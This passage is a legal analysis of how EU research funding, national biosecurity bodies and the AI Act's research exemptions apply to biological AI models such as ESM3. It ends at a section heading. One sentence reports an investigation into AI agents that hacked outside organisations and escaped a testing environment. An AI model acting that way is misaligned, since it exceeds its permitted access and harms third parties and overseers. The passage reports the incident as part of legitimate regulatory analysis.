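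The security scrutiny is the closest thing in EU research funding to a hazard review of a model. According to Misiak, it is meant to address misuse of results for crime or terrorism, and it can end in conditions or a refusal. But its tools, which include classification levels, project security officers and staff clearances, come from the protection of secret documents. Its examples of sensitive information are weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the requirements for detection devices. A security expert with a background in protecting secret documents may not know what a protein model can do.

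The Horizon Europe Regulation also gives the funder more discretion over security than over ethics. The funder carries out a security scrutiny "where appropriate" and "may" reject or terminate a project that breaks the security rules. Ethics screening is systematic, and the funder "shall" reject or terminate a project that is ethically unacceptable.

Applicants can propose safeguards before the experts do. The options in the European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) include publishing only part of the results, changing the research design and regulating exports. The note's biological example is a laboratory that reconstructs an extinct virus, and it does not cover models trained on biological data. Its advice to consider risks that will outlast the project is still well suited to such models, because released weights remain usable long after the grant ends.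 Horizon Europe's open-science rules will not force a release, since the regulation's principle for research data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

### Whether a grant's review covers a model trained later

Teams often win a grant first and apply for computing time months or years later. The ethics and security rules apply to "actions carried out under the Programme", which in practice means the project described in the grant agreement. So whether the rules cover a model depends on whether it is part of that project, not on who supplies the computer.

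If the proposal described the model and the team later trained it on a EuroHPC machine, the earlier review covers it. Any limit on sharing the weights applies wherever the training took place.

It is less clear which review covers a model that the team thinks of halfway through the grant. Every ethics report includes general terms under which grant holders should inform the funder of any substantial new ethics issue, according to the University of Ljubljana. The European Commission asks teams to report unexpected issues immediately. The funder could learn of a new model this way, but the team decides whether the issue is substantial. The wording also refers to ethics, while misuse for weapons falls under the security procedure. A team that considers the model a separate project may report nothing.

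The review does not cover a model trained after the grant has ended or with money from elsewhere. Conditions on earlier results, such as a restricted dataset, might still limit what the team can do. But under the Commission's guidance, the sanctions for breaking such conditions are reducing or terminating the grant, which lose most of their effect once the project is over.

EuroHPC may give EU-funded projects computing time without evaluating them again. Suppose ethics experts cleared a grant for a database of microbial genomes in 2024, and in 2026 the team applied for time to train a DNA model on that database. EuroHPC could treat the project as already reviewed, even though no reviewer had considered the model. An official can request the ethics report and the security section of the grant agreement and check whether either mentions the model.

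An award of EuroHPC computing time is unlikely, for now, to trigger Horizon Europe's ethics or security procedures. The award is not a grant, and the 2025 amendment put the AI factories under a different programme, Digital Europe. A court might still treat the award as an action under Horizon Europe, because EuroHPC distributes Horizon Europe money when it funds research, and the regulation does not allow bodies that distribute this money to depart from its ethics and security articles.

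### University committees and national authorities

Outside EU funding, the review depends on the country. Germany relies on ethics committees at research institutions, which its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, recommended in 2014. The committees cover security-relevant research, meaning research in any discipline whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm, so a purely computational project can qualify. A researcher can ask the committee for advice before training a model or releasing its weights. The committees' opinions are advisory and no general law backs them, although a university could act on one as an employer. A company without a university partner would not normally have such a committee.

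Since 2008, organisations in Denmark have needed a licence from the national biosecurity authority to hold or work with listed biological agents. The controls also cover some related equipment and know-how, and the authority can refuse a licence. A team that trains a model on public DNA sequences holds no listed agents, so it would need a licence only if the model or the knowledge behind it counted as controlled know-how. It is unclear how that condition would apply to model weights, so a Danish team working on dangerous viruses should ask the authority before it starts training.

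Danish university ethics procedures are unlikely to fill the gap. Denmark's ethics committees deal mainly with health research, according to *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a page for researchers at the Technical University of Denmark. The university handles AI under its rules on good scientific conduct and data protection. It treats dual-use concerns as a matter for Horizon Europe's security provisions, which don't cover projects without Horizon Europe money.

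The Biosecurity Office at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, advises the government and organisations that work with dangerous biological material. It also offers a questionnaire that helps researchers recognise dual-use risks. The office does not license research and cannot stop a project. A computational team could ask it for advice, but the questionnaire mainly covers work with organisms, so many of its questions would be hard to apply to a model.

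The strongest of these national systems is therefore the least certain to cover a model. The German committees can consider any model but cannot forbid it. The Danish and Dutch systems concern biology, so neither would normally cover a chemistry model.

### The three cases

The university consortium in case 1 has the best chance of a real hazard review. If a Horizon Europe grant pays for its DNA model, ethics experts will probably read the plan for an open release. The consortium should also answer yes to the misuse question if its training data include viruses that infect people. National security experts could then require it to keep the weights within the consortium instead of putting them on a public website. Without a grant, the consortium could still get computing time through AI for Science. A German member could take the plan to its university's committee, but the other members would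 not have to follow the advice.

The start-up in case 2 has no EU grant and uses Fast Lane, so neither of the funder's procedures applies to it. It also has no university committee. If it works only with sequence data, it would probably not need a licence of the kind Denmark requires, even if it were based there. Its investors or customers might ask about misuse, but no public body is required to. This would change if the European Innovation Council funded a project that included the protein model.

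The small company in case 3 uses Playground and has no grant either. If it had applied for one, it would have had to say whether its molecule generator could contribute to chemical weapons and promise to obtain any export licence it needed. Without an application, it has to think of both issues itself before it sends the weights abroad.

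## Deciding whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the model

Two provisions exclude research from the AI Act. Article 2(6) covers a finished model or system that exists only for science. Article 2(8) covers the work of developing any model or system, even a commercial one, until someone releases it or starts using it. Almost every project can rely on Article 2(8) during training. Disputes begin when a team shares the model or uses it for something other than science.

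### Two exemptions with different conditions

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption. The Act itself does not name them.

The scientific-use exemption covers a model or system only if its developers made it specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" and put it into service for that purpose alone. A system that a university builds to analyse cancer images, and uses only for laboratory research, meets both conditions. The exemption does not cover a lung-cancer tool that a university buys from a company, even if the university uses it only for research, because the company did not develop it for science. For the same reason, a commercial protein-design service does not become exempt when a biology laboratory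 subscribes to it.

The development-phase exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" before someone places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. Companies building products can use it. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Meszaros and colleagues think that running a diagnostic system in a hospital could count as real-world testing, even if no doctor sees the results. The limit will rarely affect biological models, because making and testing the proteins a model generates is still laboratory work, however dangerous the proteins are.

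The development phase ends when a provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply in the EU, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a user or for the provider's own use in the EU. A company can therefore put a system into service without giving it to anyone else.

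artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* reproduces the Act's explanation of the exemptions, which guides their interpretation. According to the recital, the Act should not apply to product-oriented research on AI before release or first use, but it does apply to a system that results from that research and reaches the market. The recital also keeps "any other AI system" within the Act if people merely happen to use it for research.

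The Act regulates models on their own only if they are general-purpose, so a team that releases the weights of a narrower model may have no duties as a model provider even if no exemption applies. A system built around the model, such as a website where customers enter protein sequences, can fall under other parts of the Act.

### Questions to ask in order

A team can work through the exemptions by answering five questions. An official can ask the same questions and check the answers against documents the team has already written.

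| Question | Where to look | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What did the team develop the model for? | Grant agreement, computing-time application, contracts with partners | If science was not the only purpose, only the development-phase exemption is available |
| Who developed it? | Origin of any weights the team started from | A commercial model does not become exempt because a laboratory uses it |
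| Who uses it now, and for what? | User accounts, internal projects | Regular use outside research rules out the scientific-use exemption and probably ends the development phase |
| Has anyone outside the project received it? | Repositories, online demos, customer trials, transfers | If not, the team has probably not placed it on the market, though in-house use can still matter |
| Was this in the course of a commercial activity? | Prices, licence terms, links to a business | If so, and if it was in the EU, the development phase is over |

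The application for computing time may be important evidence. A company that applied through one of EuroHPC's industrial access modes and described a future product would struggle to argue later that science was its only purpose. An award through AI for Science would help a university's case but not settle it, because EuroHPC does not decide how the AI Act applies.

The answer to the second question is less clear if the team adapts an existing general-purpose model. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models. A laboratory could therefore argue that its system is exempt because it was built for science, even though the model inside it was originally commercial. The model's supplier would keep its own duties.

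### Company money and spin-off plans

Pistillo interprets "sole purpose" as requiring that science be the only purpose both when the team trains the model and when it uses it. Meszaros and colleagues object that research is seldom so separate from business. Some public funders require a company partner even for projects with no clear application, and researchers may not know whether their work will have commercial value. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) calls the underlying division between commercial and non-commercial research outdated. Kostov (2026) argues that an exemption limited to the "sole purpose" of science may protect scientific freedom too little.

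These criticisms are fair, but Article 2(6) concerns the model's purpose, which can differ from the motives of some of its funders. A sensible test, though no court has confirmed it, is what the company receives. If a drug company co-funds a protein model and receives only the published results, science can still be the model's sole purpose. But if the contract gives the company the weights for its own drug programme, the model has a second purpose from the start.

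A planned spin-off raises the same problem. A business plan that depends on the model should matter, especially if the team wrote it before training began, but a vague hope that the work will one day be useful to industry should not, since almost any applied scientist could have it.

A university that fails the "sole purpose" condition because it has a spin-off in mind can still train and test its model under the development-phase exemption. Once the model is finished, the university has to consider whether it has already put a system into service, whereas a purely scientific group can go on using its model under the scientific-use exemption.

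A team may also later turn a scientific model into a product. The exemption then no longer covers the model, and Meszaros and colleagues ask whether it loses its exempt status retroactively. Recital 25 suggests it does not, because the duty to comply arises when the resulting system reaches the market or enters service. Bizzaro and Napolitano add that checking a trained model's compliance back to its origin would be practically impossible. But a provider may have to document how it trained the model, so a team that might commercialise its work should keep records of its data and computing from the first run.

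The opposite change, from a practical purpose to research, is harder to classify. Meszaros and colleagues describe developers who begin a tool for detecting skin cancer in patients but finish it purely for research. Read literally, the exemption would not cover the tool, because the developers did not start with science as their sole purpose. Meszaros and colleagues call the position unclear and think this result would be illogical. A team in this situation should record the new purpose before it completes development, which would at least support the argument that it built the final version for science.

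### Whether drug discovery is scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, and other EU laws give inconsistent guidance on what it means. At least one of them, the chemicals regulation REACH, defines scientific research and development, although Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. Pistillo uses the REACH definition as a guide to the AI Act.

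REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, defines scientific research and development as experiments, analysis or research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It treats product and process research as a separate category, which includes any scientific development related to a product. Pistillo derives two tests from this distinction, based on the scale of the research and its purpose. If the AI Act drew the same distinction, a company's search for a new medicine would probably count as product research, and the molecule generator it used would not qualify for the scientific-use exemption.

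The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, leads to the opposite answer. One of its recitals calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes applied research, technological development and privately funded work, so industrial drug discovery easily qualifies.

Neither law settles the question for AI, but the wording of Recital 25 weakens the narrow interpretation. The recital contrasts science with product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", so the product it refers to is the AI. A drug company that builds a generator for its own chemists is developing a medicine and may never sell the generator. Article 2(6) also covers scientific research "and development", which suggests that the exemption extends beyond basic science.

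Under the broad interpretation, however, any company with a research department could describe its in-house AI as scientific, and the "sole purpose" condition would exclude very little. Wernick and Meding (2025) take a narrower view in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, where they argue that a system which may be used for product-oriented research fails the condition. They also note that some commentators would accept certain corporate research units, such as Google Health, as scientific.

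A company probably has its best argument for the scientific-use exemption in early research, such as studying how a family of proteins works and publishing the results. Its argument is much weaker when it uses the model to improve a compound it intends to sell. Until there is an authoritative answer, a drug-discovery company should not plan around the exemption.

The amount of computing should matter less. Pistillo acknowledges that some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider. REACH's one-tonne limit also has no obvious equivalent in FLOP. A large EuroHPC award is therefore a poor reason to deny that a project is scientific.

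### What it means to put a model into service

The scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6) covers models that have been "put into service", but the Act defines putting into service only for AI systems. If that definition is applied literally, a model on its own could never qualify, and the article's reference to models would have no effect. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

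One solution is to treat a model as put into service when its developers first use it for its intended purpose. Another is to look at the system around the model. Wernick and Meding explain that adding components such as a user interface turns a model into an AI system. On either approach, a laboratory that sets up a page where its staff can enter sequences and receive predictions has probably put a model or system into service. The exemption applies if the laboratory built it only for science and the staff use it only for that purpose.

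The question matters more for companies that keep a model in-house. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally, unless the company built and uses the system only for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release.

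The argument is strong for AI systems because the definition of "putting into service" expressly includes the provider's "own use". It is weaker for a general-purpose model by itself because the Act's scope provision mentions only placing such models on the market. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97, under which a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

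The same recital also supports the companies, because it excludes a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo also concedes that "placing on the market" does not ordinarily mean in-house use, although he notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give use in internal processes as an example of it.

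A biotechnology company that uses its own protein model to design enzymes for sale is close to this line. The model never leaves the company, but it may be essential to the product. The company could argue that the enzymes are the product and the model is only a research tool, which raises the same dispute as drug discovery. Keeping the model private may not be enough to put the company outside the Act.

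### Whether posting the weights ends the exemption

Academic teams often upload their model weights to a public repository, such as Hugging Face, when they publish a paper. Wernick and Meding argue that this can bring a researcher under the Act. The research exemption in Article 2(6) refers to putting a model into service but not to placing it on the market. In their view, the exemption covers use within the institution and by direct collaborators, but perhaps not publication. They also doubt that uploading files is part of research, since the investigation is already complete.

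Meszaros and colleagues interpret the exemption more broadly. They treat a system as exempt if its developers made it solely for research and either put it into service or placed it on the market solely for that purpose. This fits Article 2(6), which exempts the system or model itself rather than a particular action by its developer. Sharing a qualifying model with other scientists should therefore not change its status.

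An unrestricted download is harder to defend as exempt, because its users need not be scientists. A drug company, or anyone else with a suitable computer, could use the weights to develop a product. Hacker and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, quoted by Pistillo, that the exemption probably ends when a system is "released into the wild", because a public release is unlikely to have science as its sole purpose. This objection is better than the one about the missing reference to the market, because it depends on the exemption's own condition.

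The researchers can also argue that a free academic release is not a commercial activity. If so, they have not placed the model on the market, and the development-phase exemption may continue. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product law, commercial activity is assessed case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. A non-profit organisation can act commercially, but occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist does not normally count as commercial.

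Wernick and Meding think "commercial" is broad enough to include professional activity, partly because the Act exempts non-professional users. That inference is doubtful because the Act uses "commercial" for supply and "non-professional" for use, which suggests that "commercial" and "professional" mean different things. A university researcher, for example, can do professional work that isn't commercial.

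A university that releases one model for free, with no company involved, has a reasonable case that it has not placed the model on the market. The case is weaker if the university regularly releases new versions or sells support, and weaker still if the free weights are meant to attract customers to a spin-off. Charging nothing does not help the case, because the Act's definition includes free supply.

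Wernick and Meding suggest that teams that still want to publish release the model alone, without a demo or other components that would make it a system. They also suggest that the team state that it shares the model solely for scientific research, limit access to that use, and make users accept that any other use may make them responsible under the Act. These terms would help show the team's intention, but Wernick and Meding admit that the effect on legal liability is uncertain and that the approach does not suit general-purpose models well.

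They also think that it fails for a model with obvious risks to health or safety. Some biological models could fall into that group, and for those a licence that anyone can accept with a click is weak protection in any case. Approving each applicant individually would be better, because the team would have stronger evidence that the model is for science and could refuse people it did not trust. However, a research-only licence may disqualify the model from the Act's relief for open-source models, which depends on freer terms.

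### Whether the exemptions are too easy to claim

A team decides for itself whether it qualifies for either exemption. It files no application, and normally no authority checks unless something prompts an inquiry. In a 2023 book chapter, Liane Colonna asked whether the research exemption was a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", meaning the use of gaps in the law to avoid stricter rules. She wrote before the EU adopted the final Act, but Wernick and Meding, who later drew on her chapter, share the concern. They want more freedom for academic publishing but oppose interpretations so generous that companies could use them to avoid their obligations.

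Meszaros and colleagues give hypothetical examples of how a developer might try to avoid the AI Act. In one, a company splits a diagnostic platform into three systems and submits only one for approved real-world testing. The other two officially remain in the laboratory but benefit from the data. In another, a Belgian company has a contractor test its system on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes would probably fail because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is located.

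The wording of Article 2(8) does not support keeping a biology or chemistry model under the research exemption by calling it "experimental" for years while customers use it. The development phase ends when the company supplies the system in the course of a commercial activity or puts it into service, whatever it calls the version. This rule is weaker in practice because an authority may not know that the company has customers.

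The fears of arbitrage and overreach can both be justified. A company with good lawyers can exploit a vague condition, and the same vagueness may lead a university without legal support not to publish a harmless model. Clearer rules would help with both problems, and Bizzaro and Napolitano call for detailed guidelines and predictable safe harbours for researchers.

### Guidance and the 2026 amendments

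The European Commission has known about the uncertainty for some time. Its planning text *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* acknowledges requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. The Commission's Interoperable Europe website mentions the same requests, along with guidance planned for 2026. No guidance dedicated to the two exemptions appears to have come out by early December 2026.

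The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law amending the Act, does not seem to have resolved the disputes either. The main changes in law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), concern deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, data for detecting bias and the AI Office's powers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the Act still applies to providers who place systems or general-purpose models on the market or put systems into service. A team that relies on an exemption should still check the exemption's exact wording in the current consolidated Act.

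In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Wyber expects that an agreed definition could become a reference point for other EU laws. It would not automatically apply to the AI Act, but it could influence how a court or the Commission interprets the same term there.

The AI Office may have to take a position sooner. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The case does not involve biological models, but a decision could show when the AI Office considers the development phase to be over.

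### A hazardous model can be exempt

Both exemptions depend on what a model is for and whether anyone has released it or started using it, not on what it can do. Suppose a university trains a model to predict which mutations would help a virus escape immunity, and only its own virologists use it. The scientific-use exemption covers that model. A company that sells a tool for predicting disease resistance in wheat gets no such exemption, even though its model may be useless to an attacker.

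Under Recital 25, researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. But recitals are not binding, and this one does not make anyone responsible for checking. Article 2(8) is binding and requires development work to comply with other EU law. That includes the Dual-Use Regulation, which has its own, differently worded exception for research.

The comparison with REACH could, in theory, make a model's hazards relevant to whether the exemption applies. REACH's definition of scientific research requires controlled conditions, which, according to official guidance cited by Pistillo, include measures to limit people's exposure to a substance and its risks. By analogy, a laboratory that released dangerous model weights without safeguards might no longer be doing scientific research in the legal sense. This reading would be attractive for biosecurity, but the AI Act's exemptions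 do not mention controlled conditions, and Pistillo leaves open how far the comparison should go.

### The three cases

The university consortium in case 1 is exempt while it trains and tests its DNA model. If it has no commercial purpose, it can also use the finished model for its own research under the scientific-use exemption. The planned open release puts its exempt status at risk. The consortium could reasonably argue that a free, one-off academic release is not commercial, but it could no longer show that science was the model's only use, because anyone could download the weights. It is safer to assume that the exemption ends on the day of the upload and to find out beforehand whether the model is general-purpose. Limiting access to approved researchers would make the exemption easier to defend, while a contract giving a company the weights for product development would make it much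 harder to defend, even before the release.

The start-up in case 2 cannot use the scientific-use exemption, because it is developing its protein model to sell access. Selling only to universities would not change this, since the customers' purpose does not make the company's product scientific. The development-phase exemption covers the start-up's training run and internal tests, but it ends no later than when the first customer in the EU uses the service. A free trial would count as use if it were part of the company's business. If the start-up abandoned its commercial plans before launch and gave the model to a university for research, the result would be unclear, as in the skin-cancer example.

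The small company in case 3 can train its hundreds of molecule generators under the development-phase exemption. If its chemists then use the best one to look for medicines, the company may have put a system into service, and the scientific-use exemption would apply only if industrial drug discovery counts as science. Sending the weights to the partner outside the EU probably does not by itself place the model on the EU market, so the AI Act would hardly apply to the transfer, whether or not the work is scientific. This would change if the partner offered a service based on the model to customers in the EU. It could also change if the partner ran the system abroad and sent the resulting molecules back for use in the EU, because the Act can cover foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used there.

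## Deciding whether the model is general-purpose

The AI Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones, so a team that can no longer rely on a research exemption has to decide whether its model is general-purpose. If the model produces only protein sequences, DNA or molecules, it probably isn't general-purpose under the European Commission's current guidelines, however much computing was used to train it. The Act's definition is more open to interpretation, and biosecurity researchers disagree about whether it could cover the largest biological models.

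### What the Act's definition requires

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. How the provider releases the model does not affect whether it qualifies. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

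Most biological models easily meet the condition about downstream systems. For example, software for designing vaccines, enzymes or crops can use a protein model's scores for different mutations. The other two conditions are harder to apply because the Act doesn't define generality or explain how to count tasks.

The recitals help only a little. The European Commission (2025) started from Recital 97 when it consulted on its guidelines, but that recital mostly repeats the criteria of generality and range of tasks. Under Recital 98, which is more concrete, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by filling in hidden letters. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly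 produce content such as text, audio, images or video.

These recitals support different conclusions about biology models. The protein model in case 2 has 3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, so it fits Recital 98 almost word for word if it learns by self-supervision. But it is quite unlike the examples in Recital 99.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission set out its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). It decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible and chose a test that developers could check more easily. Under paragraph 17, a model should normally count as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

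The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as the typical training compute for a model with about a billion parameters and a large dataset. Its annex lists eight such models, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

An earlier working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained in a footnote that it raised the threshold because it considered several of its original reference models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Academic groups or non-profits had trained these models only for research. The protein model in case 2, at 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, would have exceeded the draft threshold but is well below the final one.

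In paragraph 19, the Commission explains the output condition. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type of data gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but they can still produce content for many purposes.

Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions, so there are four possible outcomes.

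| | Wide range of distinct tasks | Narrow set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meets paragraph 17 | General-purpose, such as a model trained on broad internet text | Not general-purpose, such as a model that only transcribes speech |
| Does not meet paragraph 17 | General-purpose "exceptionally"; the Commission gives no example | Not general-purpose, such as a model that only plays chess or only models weather or physical systems |

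Most of the Commission's examples of excluded models were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. They include models that only generate music, create sound effects or repair damaged images. A large training run therefore doesn't by itself make a model general-purpose. The Commission gives no example of the outcome that matters most for biology.

### Whether the guidelines still apply

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule" and calls for a case-by-case assessment.

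The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and it may start using benchmarks to identify general-purpose models. It appears not to have published a revision by early December 2026. In May 2026, the page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. The 2026 amendments to the Act also seem to have left the approach unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, still describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

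The classification has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. A team that decides its model is not general-purpose should be able to explain why.

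### ESM3 and its training compute

The debate over biological models has centred on ESM3, a family of protein models that the company EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024. ESM3 processes a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function together. A user can enter part of a sequence, the positions of a few atoms or keywords for a function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes, Rao and colleagues used it to design a fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to the closest known one (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2024).

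*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The paper focuses on the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it, but wrongly gives that version's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training details from Hayes and colleagues show that this figure is for the largest version.

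| ESM3 version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Relative to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, shorter run | 1.4 billion | About 80 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 150 times lower |
| Small, longer run | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 37 times lower |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | About a quarter |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost 11 times higher |

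The compute formula confirms this, because a model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to process about 127 trillion tokens to use 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 165 times the 771 billion unique tokens in ESM3's training set. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, also gives this figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", and the announcement in Biohub's *ESM3* pairs a figure of over 10²⁴ FLOP with 98 billion parameters.

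With this correction, the downloadable model fails the compute condition in paragraph 17 as well as the output condition, which Qureshi and colleagues treat as the only obstacle. Even if the AI Office accepted protein sequences as language, paragraph 17 would cover only the large version, which users access through the company's online service.

### Whether protein sequences count as language

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that ESM3's large version could already meet paragraph 17. The Commission requires a model to generate language but never specifies human language. ESM3 processes and generates sequences of amino acids, whose combinations carry meaning much as words do. The guidelines mention "natural language" in an example of a covered model, but Hopkins points out that the examples are not exhaustive. A Commission footnote slightly supports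 this argument by counting computer code as text.

Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission meant human language. They rely on paragraph 19, where the Commission mentions speech and justifies the condition by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

This is the better interpretation. A protein model may store a lot of biological knowledge in its weights, but nobody can use amino-acid sequences to ask it about history or to have it explain an experiment. The Commission's chess example also counts against the broad reading. Chess has a standard notation of letters and numbers, so a chess model could easily generate language if any meaningful string of symbols qualified. Yet the Commission uses chess to illustrate a model that fails the output condition. Under the broad reading, SMILES strings would also be language, as would almost any other data that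 can be written as a sequence.

ESM3 receives some input derived from human language, although Qureshi and colleagues write that it receives none at any stage. Its function keywords come from a vocabulary of 68,103 terms, which Hayes and colleagues extracted from written descriptions of proteins. A separate decoder can also turn the model's predictions back into keywords. But choosing labels from a fixed list falls far short of communicating or reasoning in language, so the keywords probably do not bring ESM3 within paragraph 17.

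### Whether a model can be general within biology

Hopkins's other argument is stronger and avoids the dispute over language. Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the main criterion is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss paragraph 20, but their list of ESM3's abilities supports the argument. The model can write new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given structure, identify a protein's functions and improve a design over several rounds.

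These could be counted as five tasks or as one, since all of them can be described as filling in missing information about a protein. A text-to-image model can also be described as doing one thing, turning words into pictures, yet the Commission accepts that such models can serve a wide range of tasks. It treats a model that repairs damaged images as narrow, even though the images could show anything. The Commission seems to care more about how many different things a user can accomplish than about the variety of subjects. ESM3 does fairly well by that measure, since predicting the structure of a known protein and designing a new enzyme are different jobs.

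The Act gives this argument some support. Article 3(63) does not require a model to work in several fields. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This suggests that a model that works with such sequences can be general-purpose, although the legislators may have been thinking of chatbots that can also read DNA.

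Qureshi and colleagues also think ESM3 closely resembles the excluded models of weather patterns or physical systems. But the Commission treats narrowness as a separate question in that example. It first observes that such a model does not generate text, speech, images or video, then adds that being able to perform only a narrow set of tasks confirms the exclusion. The example does not settle whether a scientific model that can do many things is general-purpose.

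The definition requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks itself and also to be useful as a component. Hopkins also suggests that even narrow biological models could qualify because of what they can do together, since one model's output, such as a viral genome, can be another's input. This argument is less convincing because usefulness as a component meets only the second condition.

Paragraph 20 sets no minimum compute, so if the range of tasks makes ESM3's large version general-purpose, the small version might qualify too, because it performs the same kinds of task. It could be excluded only if it did not perform them "competently". Hayes and colleagues found that the larger versions were better at solving the hardest prompts, but the Commission has not said how well a model must do in biology to count as competent.

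The case for treating ESM3's large version as general-purpose is therefore weak under paragraph 17 but respectable under paragraph 20. Qureshi and colleagues are probably right that the guidelines, as most developers would read them, exclude ESM3. But they go too far in concluding that the guidelines offer no clear route to a different result, because the AI Office could apply paragraph 20 without amending the guidelines. Even then, the developer would have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is the deadline for providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

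### What the compute threshold catches

A EuroHPC applicant can estimate from the size of an award whether a training run could exceed 10²³ FLOP. The table uses the H100 rate from the three cases, and a third of that rate for Leonardo's older chips.

| Computing time | GPU-hours | Approximate compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fast Lane allocation | 50,000 (H100) | 7 × 10²² FLOP | Below |
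| 2024 science award on Leonardo | 200,000 (A100 generation) | 10²³ FLOP | At the threshold |
| 2024 science award on MareNostrum 5 | 128,000 (H100) | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Above |
| CureCraft's award, if in GPU-hours | 600,000 (H100) | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Above |

A single Fast Lane award should not be enough to cross the threshold. The European Commission's worked examples assume that chips run at 50% of their theoretical peak, rather than the 40% used here, which would raise the Fast Lane figure to 8.9 × 10²² FLOP, still below the threshold. A team using H100s would need to reach about 56% to cross it. A team might also cross it with newer chips or with lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster and which the Commission counts in the same way as any other arithmetic.

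Only computing that directly updates the model's parameters counts for this test, which excludes abandoned runs of other models and evaluations of the finished one. A team that continued training the same model under a second award would have to add up the computing from both awards. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, but it expects providers to document their method and assumptions.

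Crossing the threshold changes little for a model that generates only biological sequences, because the model still does not meet the output condition. CureCraft could use its full award to train a protein model, and the model would still fall outside paragraph 17. The threshold matters much more to a team whose model also generates text.

### Biology models joined to a language model

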